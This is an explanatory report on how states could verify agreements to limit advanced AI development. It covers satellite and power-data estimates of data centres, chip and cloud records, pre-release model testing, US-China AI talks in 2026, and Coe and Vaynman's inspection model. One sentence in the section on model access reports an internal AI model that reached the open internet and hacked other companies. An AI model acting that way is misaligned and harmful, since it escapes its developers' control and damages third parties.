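# Verification of AI Development: Unequal Monitoring and Trust Between States

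## What verification of AI development is and where states are unequal

Verification is any process that parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are complying. The term comes from arms control, where governments have used satellites, inspectors and data exchanges to check on each other's missiles. Researchers now ask whether similar methods could allow states to agree to limit or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such an agreement might cap the size of systems, require certain tests before release, or impose a pause. A government that complied would want to know whether its rivals were complying too, and governments differ greatly in how much they can find out.

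*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares states without verification to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Two governments might both prefer to develop AI more slowly but keep racing because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. Better verification can change which agreements are possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

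### What there is to monitor

Monitoring means collecting information, and verification means using it to judge whether a state is complying with an agreement. For example, monitoring might produce a photograph of a new building with heavy power lines running into it, but two people with the same photograph can disagree about whether the building breaks the agreement.

A monitor of AI development could look at chips, data centres, training runs or finished models. The chips are specialised processors that supply the processing power, or compute, that AI models need. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. During a training run, which is a long computation, the chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The finished model is a file containing those numbers, and anyone with the file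 and enough chips can run it.

A monitor can count chips and photograph or visit buildings. Training runs are harder to monitor because a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering users' questions from the outside. A finished model is even harder to track because its owner can copy the file and send it abroad electronically.

This is why most proposals start from compute. An AI developer also needs data and algorithms, but these are information, which gives off no heat and needs no power lines. An important algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. Harack and colleagues argue that compute is easier to place verifiable controls on because it is a physical asset. They add that nobody can develop or run AI without hardware, and that specialised chips far outperform other kinds. They therefore expect controls on chips to stay relevant even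 if methods of building AI change.

There are limits to this. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same amount of compute produces a much more capable model. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer under a fixed cap on compute could after two years do what had once taken four times the permitted amount. As in other areas of arms control, a state can also open a declared data centre to show that it complies, but showing that it has no undeclared one is much harder.

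Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres may compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. This forecast depends on equipment that states have yet to develop and install. Even then, the researchers expect only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons.

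### Monitoring with and without consent

Unilateral monitoring is monitoring that a state does without the monitored state's help. Much of it relies on national technical means, the term in 1970s arms-control treaties for satellites, signals interception and other sensing used without the other state's consent. Using human spies and reading foreign newspapers are also unilateral. Cooperative monitoring needs the monitored state's consent, as when it admits inspectors or lets a rival install measuring equipment. Under a mutual agreement, each government has to demonstrate its own compliance and check the other's.

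Harack and colleagues think that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply. They doubt that these methods can show what the chips are computing, since states lack reliable access to such detail. If they are right, a treaty that limited only data centre construction could rely heavily on satellites, but a treaty about training runs would need cooperation. Cooperation involves a transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that proves compliance may also make the monitored state less secure.

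Confidence-building measures are much less demanding. War on the Rocks (2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps by which rivals reduce opacity and keep in touch, hoping to avoid a war that neither wants. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American officials used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments added an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. Such measures are easy to abandon. Governments share information about their armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop.

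A hotline may make an accident less dangerous, but it carries only what the sender chooses to share. A government that wants to know whether its rival has told it everything needs another way to find out.

### Trust and the chance of being caught

From here on, "trust" is used in its stricter sense, to mean one state's belief that another intends to keep its commitments. People who say that verification builds trust may instead mean confidence that a violation would be caught. A state can have that confidence even when it thinks a rival's intentions are thoroughly bad.

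Suppose a government gains *G* from cheating in secret and loses *L* if it is caught, and the other side would discover the violation with probability *p*. A government that weighs nothing else gains on average from cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is three times *G*, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. Monitoring raises *p*, whereas trust concerns what the other government would do if *p* were zero.

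So two governments that don't trust each other at all could sign an agreement if *p* and *L* were large enough, but neither value is guaranteed to be. *L* depends on whether the injured party is able and willing to respond. Discovery also has to come early, because once a forbidden training run has finished, its owner can hide copies of the model. The calculation also uses the same *p* for both sides, though in practice it would differ between them.

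### Three inequalities

States are unequal, first, in their ability to observe each other. A government with its own imaging satellites can photograph a construction site deep inside a rival's territory, while one without them has to buy the picture from a company or ask an ally for it, and either may refuse.

They are also unequal in their exposure to being seen. Even if two states had identical satellites, one of them might be much easier to read. Data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, when, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), voters from both parties showed their opposition to unfettered growth in building them. A foreign analyst can follow that kind of quarrel in the local press. In a closed society, where the government controls the newspapers and keeps planning records to itself, the analyst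 would probably have to find the same building from orbit. (Openness has its limits here. It exposes buildings more than it exposes training methods, which American companies guard as trade secrets.)

The remaining inequality is in how well states can use what their inspectors see. If inspectors from two countries walk through the same data centre, both may notice how its operator has wired the chips together to waste less time. But if only one of the countries has the advanced chips and engineers needed to copy the arrangement, the other can do nothing with what its inspector learned.

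These inequalities need not all favour the same state. A small, open country with good engineers might be poor at monitoring others and heavily exposed itself, but well able to use whatever it learned. The inequalities also have different remedies. An ally's satellite pictures can help a state monitor others, but they do not make it less exposed or better able to use what the pictures show.

Equal inspection rights can still require a closed state to reveal more than an open one. Inspectors in a closed society may learn a good deal that no outsider knew, whereas those in an open society will partly confirm what their government has already read in public sources. The closed state therefore has a reason to resist inspection even if it does not plan to cheat.

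### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have talked about AI since 2024 without agreeing to any verification. Their officials first met about AI in Geneva that May, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was written ahead of the 2026 talks, that was still the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries, and the Geneva channel had not continued after the change of government in Washington.

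The present round of talks began on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Chinese officials did not at first say whether they accepted the proposal. Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

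The US and Chinese accounts differ in ways that may matter. The White House announced that the two countries would establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that it also claimed both leaders had agreed on that term. In the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, quoted by War on the Rocks, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", with added commitments to prevent misuse and to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the September talks inside the existing economic and trade consultations. This could make the dialogue vulnerable if trade relations worsen.

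War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because neither has a verification or enforcement mechanism. Before the summit, according to ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America suggested a slightly stronger arrangement, in which both sides would use a channel to share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents. If the two sides only notify each other of incidents, silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the other side has decided not to report it, and the state with better monitoring has a better chance of telling which.

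On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release in the next stage, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted. The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN.

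Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, before that round. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, so the claim relies on Bessent's account. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's version is broader than Bessent's and describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement.

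Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ did not report what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His Commerce Department tightened export rules in the week of the summit to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

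Talks with wider membership are also at an early stage. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, where the Secretary-General called for a global governance system (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

No US-China agreement made public from Lima to Shenzhen gives either government a right to inspect the other's chips, data centres or models. Each has to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is honouring the understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

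## Who can monitor AI development today

A government with no right to inspect a rival's data centres can still learn about them from satellites, spies, company records and the rival's finished models. Some of these sources are available almost exclusively to a few states, while a student with a laptop can use others. Anyone can look up roughly how many chips are in a very large data centre in Tennessee, but very few people know what those chips computed last week, and most of those people work for companies rather than governments.

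### Satellite images and power data

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it must get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains in its *Methodology* that its analysts identify these sites from above by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory is unlikely to have all three.

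They then work from the cooling to the chips. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and almost all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat. So

power of the computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its supporting hardware draw gives an estimate of the number of chips.

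At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is easily accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one, but not to settle a dispute over whether a 500 MW site had broken a 450 MW limit.

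The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Analysts use the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as a common unit for chips of different speeds. To decide when each building began operating, Epoch looked in satellite images for the coloured smears left by spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. It also used a local government notice about one building's completion. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch checked its power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. The chips aren't visible in the images, so Epoch inferred their type and number partly from Huawei's sales.

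Epoch buys high-resolution images from vendors such as the American company Vantor and the European company Airbus. It also uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not to count cooling fans. A government without its own satellites can use the same images if the few companies that sell them and those companies' home governments allow it.

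A determined violator could also make the pictures less useful. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that it might build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or place the data centre inside a power plant. Some sites are hard to interpret even though nobody is hiding them. An Amazon data centre of the standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

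Monitors can also use electricity records. Wasil and colleagues point out that a monitor could estimate how much computing a site did from the power it received, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. In the United States some of these records are public. Cleanview, a data vendor, learned from a May 2025 utility document that the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. Its operator originally had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs at one point showed 35. An analyst with only the permits would have badly underestimated the site's power supply. In countries that don't publish such documents, a foreign monitor might have to steal the grid data or install its own sensors.

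None of this shows what the chips are doing. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the plans, says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them. Satellite images would not show whether it later started training models there.

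### What public registers cover

Public registers of data centres have grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a register of 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later, the register covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the register covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how much compute the world has.

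Most of the sites are in the United States. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each, so these five states account for 37. Epoch's overview gives no total for China. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the register more balanced, but it learns of many sites through news reports and company announcements, which are easier to find in the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to track data centres, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

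National shares are less certain than the figures for single sites. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a separate database, put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025. The first chips at Colossus 2, now the largest known AI data centre, came online after that. The database also relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports, so it would understate the share of a country whose companies disclosed little.

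Estimates of China's total compute vary widely, but two published by the newsletter ChinaTalk are close, although different analysts produced them and did not compare results until they had finished. One counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started from the compute that Chinese AI services and training would need and got 2.8 million.

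The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on an uncertain assumption. The second analyst calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of its chips were working at any one time. The analyst considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million through foreign cloud companies, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* in the Russian trade publication ServerNews (2026). This total is almost 2 million higher than ChinaTalk's figures, a gap larger than Epoch's estimate for the whole of Colossus 2, though some of the difference may be growth between the dates of the estimates. Independent analysts can measure a known building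 to within a factor of 1.4 and still miss a substantial part of a country's compute.

### Intelligence services

A state can use spies and intercepted messages to learn about things that photographs don't show, such as a laboratory's training plans or the computers that schedule its work. The United States and China both have large intelligence services that do this, while most states have much smaller ones.

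In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress argued that American agencies should collect more information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, semiconductor companies and the laboratories' computer systems, and bring the work together in one joint organisation. It also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it, much as the agencies track fissile material to support international nuclear inspectors. The institute presumably thinks the agencies don't yet do all this well, but outsiders can't tell how much the agencies know. When ChinaTalk published its own estimate of Chinese compute, it hoped that the US government had a credible secret one.

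Unlike satellites, intelligence can in principle establish that a particular training run took place. But it isn't dependable, since a source may know about one laboratory and nothing about the others. A government with good evidence may also be unable to show it to anyone. If it accuses a rival of a forbidden training run and produces the rival's internal messages, the rival will look for the leak and close it. Other states then have to decide whether to believe an accusation they can't check.

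An insider can sometimes provide similar evidence without a spy agency's help. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. They accept that a determined government might stop employees from contacting anyone abroad. An engineer at a Chinese or American laboratory who told a foreign government about a secret training run would risk much more than a banker who reported fraud to a regulator in his own country.

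### Chip makers and cloud companies

A chip maker knows how many chips it has sold, which types, and to whom. This gives American companies, and potentially their government, useful information about China's computing power. The Institute for Progress expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews. Since January 2026 the US government has also considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China under certain conditions, and each application adds to its records.

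Chip makers' records have gaps. A maker knows who first bought its chips, but smugglers may move them through several companies and countries, and unless the chips can report their own location, the maker may never learn where they ended up. American companies also have no record of the chips Huawei makes and sells in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships worldwide, so this gap is still fairly small. It will grow if China replaces foreign chips with its own.

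States without a chip industry can use customs records to look for violations. If a country suddenly imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres needed, Wasil and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a violation. A violator could avoid this check by making chips domestically or using older ones. Even complete sales records can't show whether a buyer is training models, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to run one.

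Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are closer to the training run itself. They have to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, in order to send the bill. Suppose a customer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the customer achieved 40% of that, the total would be

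20,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs as of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations. The cloud company would therefore have good reason to suspect that the customer had trained a large model, especially if all the chips had run together continuously. But it might not know what the model could do, or who the customer was if the account belonged to a shell company.

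ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses this rented compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. This will matter more if the Institute for Progress is right that foreign cloud companies' share of the compute available to China will grow from a little over a fifth today to nearly a third by the end of 2027.

If the Commerce Department's November export rules keep Chinese firms from using advanced American chips abroad, the US government will probably see less of what those firms do. They will have less compute, but a larger share of it will be in China, where no foreign cloud company has billing records of its use.

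Countries that host such data centres can also gather information about them. Epoch's register includes two sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, for example. Malaysia has no leading AI laboratory, but its authorities can ask for a building's plans and electricity contracts, or send someone to inspect it. Malaysia may be better placed to monitor those two sites than the United States or China.

### Access to models before release

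Testing a model before its release can show what it can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software weaknesses. The United States is the clearest example of how a government gets access to models for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Asia Society. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons.

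A June 2026 executive order added a classified process for judging models' cyber abilities. The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. All of this is voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

The Chinese government has a different kind of access to its own companies' models. Developers of large language models must pass security assessments to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. But Asia Society finds that China has no clearly empowered body for judging the risks of the most advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Chinese testers do not appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI's testers do.

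Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo also test models but have no legal power to demand access. They see only what a company agrees to show them, and the same is largely true of the US government's CAISI. A government can therefore test a model thoroughly without knowing whether the company has a more capable one that it uses only internally.

Outsiders used to know more about how AI companies made their models. The Institute for Progress notes that OpenAI published detailed information on the design and training of GPT-3 in 2020. Companies now keep most of this information to themselves, and American law rarely requires them to disclose it. The institute says that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

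Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. American agencies could still read the results, but a foreign government that had relied on the published reports could not.

### Whose models are easier to examine

The United States can examine China's leading models more easily than China can examine America's. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An American laboratory can download the weights, run the model on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes without telling the developer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey compiled from public reporting, reports that a joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 found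 its cyber abilities well below those of the newest American models.

Leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights secret. A Chinese researcher can usually only send a model questions and study the answers, while the company can watch the account and close it. Even this access may not be available. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but officials in Washington may take this as a way of asking for American technology.

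A developer can learn a lot from another developer's model by sending it enough questions. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Institute for Progress considers this a major reason Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, although it estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training as China. The US government has accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, and China rejects the accusation. If the accusation is true, some Chinese companies have studied the behaviour of American models very closely.

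Published weights are also of limited use for monitoring. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data). Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it used. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights where the developer trained the model or whether it has a better one that it hasn't published. The developer can also keep later models secret.

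Open weights probably do more than anything else to spread the ability to examine models. A university in Brazil with the necessary chips and engineers can test Kimi K3 in much the same way as an American government laboratory can.

Public permits, utility documents and stock market filings make American data centres easier to examine than Chinese ones. Without inspections, a limit on data centres would be easier to verify in the United States, while a limit on what released models can do would be easier to verify in China.

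### Colossus 2 from outside and inside

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. Its history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how much an outsider can learn about such a site. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment, and gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi. The turbines looked connected by October.

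SpaceX later described the site in a filing that American companies must make before selling shares to the public. The filing listed about 110,000 processors using 210 MW in the first group of chips. In June 2026, Epoch calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, while the filing implied at least 830 MW. These figures agree well, but the comparison was not a blind test because Epoch used the filing to build its timeline.

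By the end of November, Epoch estimated the site at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. An outsider can calculate from this that the chips, running at full speed, could perform at most about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days, but not what share of those operations went into training, which could be anywhere from none to all.

The timing of a training run is even harder to establish. Working together at 40% of their top speed, all the chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two and a half hours, which is enough for one of the largest training runs of 2024. The building would look the same in a satellite image taken the next day, with the same fans running.

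Epoch lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor as users of the site. It knows about Anthropic and Cursor because the companies announced their arrangements. Such arrangements are often secret at other sites. Outsiders don't know how the three companies divide the chips.

Nvidia knows what it supplied and when. SpaceXAI operates the building and can see how much power each part uses and which customer has which machines. It also knows what it is training there, but may know little about what Anthropic does with its rented chips. Only Anthropic can say for certain which of its models were trained there.

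The US government can ask all these companies for information and, if the law allows, compel them to give it. CAISI may also be able to test the resulting models under its arrangements with Anthropic and xAI. China can't do either, but it has its own satellites and the same public documents, so it should know at least as much about the site's size as Epoch does.

A government with no satellites and no AI institute can still read Epoch's estimates and SpaceX's filing, look at free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharper ones. It could then say with reasonable confidence how large Colossus 2 is and how fast it has grown, but not whether anyone there had carried out a forbidden training run.

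This government would find it much harder to monitor a site that nobody had announced. Epoch's central estimate is that its register still omits more than half of the world's AI compute. The government would have to find an unlisted data centre itself or rely on another state's account of it.

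## The view that verification gives the better monitor a military advantage

Inspections could fill many of the gaps that satellites leave. An inspector inside a data centre could ask which chips had worked together last month and for how long. But inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, and their government may put that information to military use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons. They wrote about missiles, warships and armies, and others have since applied their argument to AI.

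Arming is expensive. Armed forces used about 2.2% of the world's production in 2016, and rivals that both arm may end up no stronger relative to each other. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to limit their arms, as in the prisoner's dilemma, is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect it. With enough inspectors in enough places, each side would discover any violation at once and wouldn't need to trust the other's intentions. So states must have some further reason for keeping inspectors out.

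Suppose an inspector visits an army base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles. The visit may also show how well soldiers guard the base, what other weapons they keep there and how an enemy could best attack it. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state wouldn't gain from it (the transparency requirement), but it must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep to the deal (the security requirement). No deal is possible if inspections intrusive enough to meet the first requirement would violate the second.

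A state with nothing to hide may therefore still refuse inspections, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq before 2003, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

### The model

Coe and Vaynman model the argument as a game between a monitoring state, A, and a monitored state, B. Each wants as large a share as it can get of a disputed good worth 1 in each period. A unit received next period is worth only δ today. If δ is 0.9, all the periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

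In each period, A either offers B a share or starts a conflict, which ends the game. "Conflict" here includes an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up by A, since each involves some loss to A and is meant to stop B from getting ahead. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then secretly decides whether to try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out immediately, because B wants to use its new strength to demand a larger share. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt.

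The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real dispute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | 0.05 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance that A detects an attempt when B is closed to inspectors | 0.2 |
| τ_o | The same chance when B is open to inspectors | 0.6 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | Value of a conflict to A and to B if B is unarmed and closed | 4 and 4 |
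| W_n^A, W_n^B | Value of a conflict to A and to B if B has newly armed | 2 and 6 |
| W_o^A | Value of a conflict to A if B is unarmed and open | 5.0 or 6.5 |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | Value to A and to B of having no deal | 5.74 and 4 |
| S | What a deal would save, compared with having no deal | 0.26 |

Without a deal, B tries to arm whenever it can, and A already expects this. B keeps inspectors out because what they saw would help A in a conflict, not to hide the arming.

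The last two rows of the table follow from the others. B can get 4 by fighting, so A has to offer it at least that much. (B could also accept nothing and keep trying to arm, but Coe and Vaynman's formula makes this worth only about 2.58.) B's attempts cost

k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)) = 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.26

on average before one succeeds. A gets what remains, 10 − 4 − 0.26 = 5.74. This is more than the 4 it would get from a conflict, so it puts up with the arming. The 0.26 is pure waste. A deal would save it, and A could use the saving to reward B for not arming.

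### A deal without inspections

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal in which B stays closed:

δ(λ + τ_c(1 − λ))S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_c^B).

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k on an attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt succeeds, B will have W_n^B next period instead of the V_c^B it would have without a deal. The factor δ discounts this benefit because it comes a period later.

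The left side is what B risks losing. S is the largest reward A can offer without ending up worse off than with no deal. A withdraws the reward if it learns of the attempt, which happens if the attempt succeeds (probability λ) or if it fails and A detects it (probability τ_c(1 − λ)).

In the example, B's temptation to cheat is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 0.13. If A's chance of detecting an attempt, τ_c, is 0.2, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 0.26 ≈ 0.07, which is less than the temptation, so B would cheat and A won't make the deal. The loss equals the temptation when τ_c is about 0.50. If A's satellites and spies could detect half of all attempts in the period when B makes them, A could do without inspectors.

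The required chance of detection rises if B can arm faster or would gain more by doing so. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state that is good at nuclear engineering. Limiting it to a hundred warheads would need less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few secret warheads would matter much less if it already had a hundred. Similarly, if the first AI model above some level of ability would change the military balance, a ban on all such models should need closer monitoring than a cap on how many each side could train.

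### A deal with inspections

Suppose B now admits inspectors, and A's chance of detecting an attempt rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this kind of deal. One is the transparency requirement again, with τ_o in place of τ_c:

δ(λ + τ_o(1 − λ))S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B).

V_p^B is what B gets if A discovers the cheating. A can now punish B either by returning to the situation without a deal, which is worth V_c^A to A, or by starting a conflict while its inspectors' knowledge is fresh, which is worth W_o^A. A will choose whichever is worth more, and V_p^B and S have to match that choice.

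The security requirement is new:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ(λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B) ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already split before either can break the deal. The next term, δW_o^A, is what A would get by starting a conflict in the next period, using what its inspectors had learned. The remaining terms on the left are what B would get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. B would lose k and then either succeed, which is worth W_n^B, or fail and go back to having no deal. The right side is the value of everything in dispute. If the amounts A and B could each get by breaking the deal add up to more than this, no division of it would satisfy them both.

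Take a case in which inspections raise the value of a conflict to A from 4 to 5.0. A would still rather return to having no deal, worth 5.74, than fight. B's expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.26 ≈ 0.15, which is more than the temptation of 0.13, so the inspections are transparent enough. The left side of the security requirement comes to

1 + 4.5 − 0.05 + 3.78 = 9.23,

which is less than 10. The deal works.

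If the same inspections raise the value of a conflict to 6.5, the sum becomes

1 + 5.85 − 0.05 + 3.78 = 10.58,

and there is no deal. The inspectors are just as good at detecting cheating as before, and B may have no wish to cheat. But A would need at least 6.5 to leave B alone, while B could get about 4.14 by closing its doors and arming. Together they would need 10.64 and there is only 10 to share. A can't solve this by offering B a larger share, because that would leave less than 6.5 for itself. Nor would a promise not to attack help, since B has no means of holding A to it. In this example the deal fails once W_o^A exceeds about 5.86.

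### Why a deal is always possible without the trade-off

Suppose instead that inspectors learned nothing of military value, so that W_o^A equaled W_c^A. The two rivals would then always reach a deal, however tempting it was for B to cheat (Corollary 2). B could open up until A was likely enough to detect cheating, which wouldn't require perfect monitoring. B would have no reason to refuse, since it would do better with the deal than without it.

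Coe and Vaynman explain this surprising result with an extreme case, in which B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. A deal with perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off, because if B cheated, A would know immediately and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. Both states would also save the cost of an arms race. So the danger of cheating can't by itself explain why states fail to agree. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the obstacle is what inspectors learn besides whether a state is cheating.

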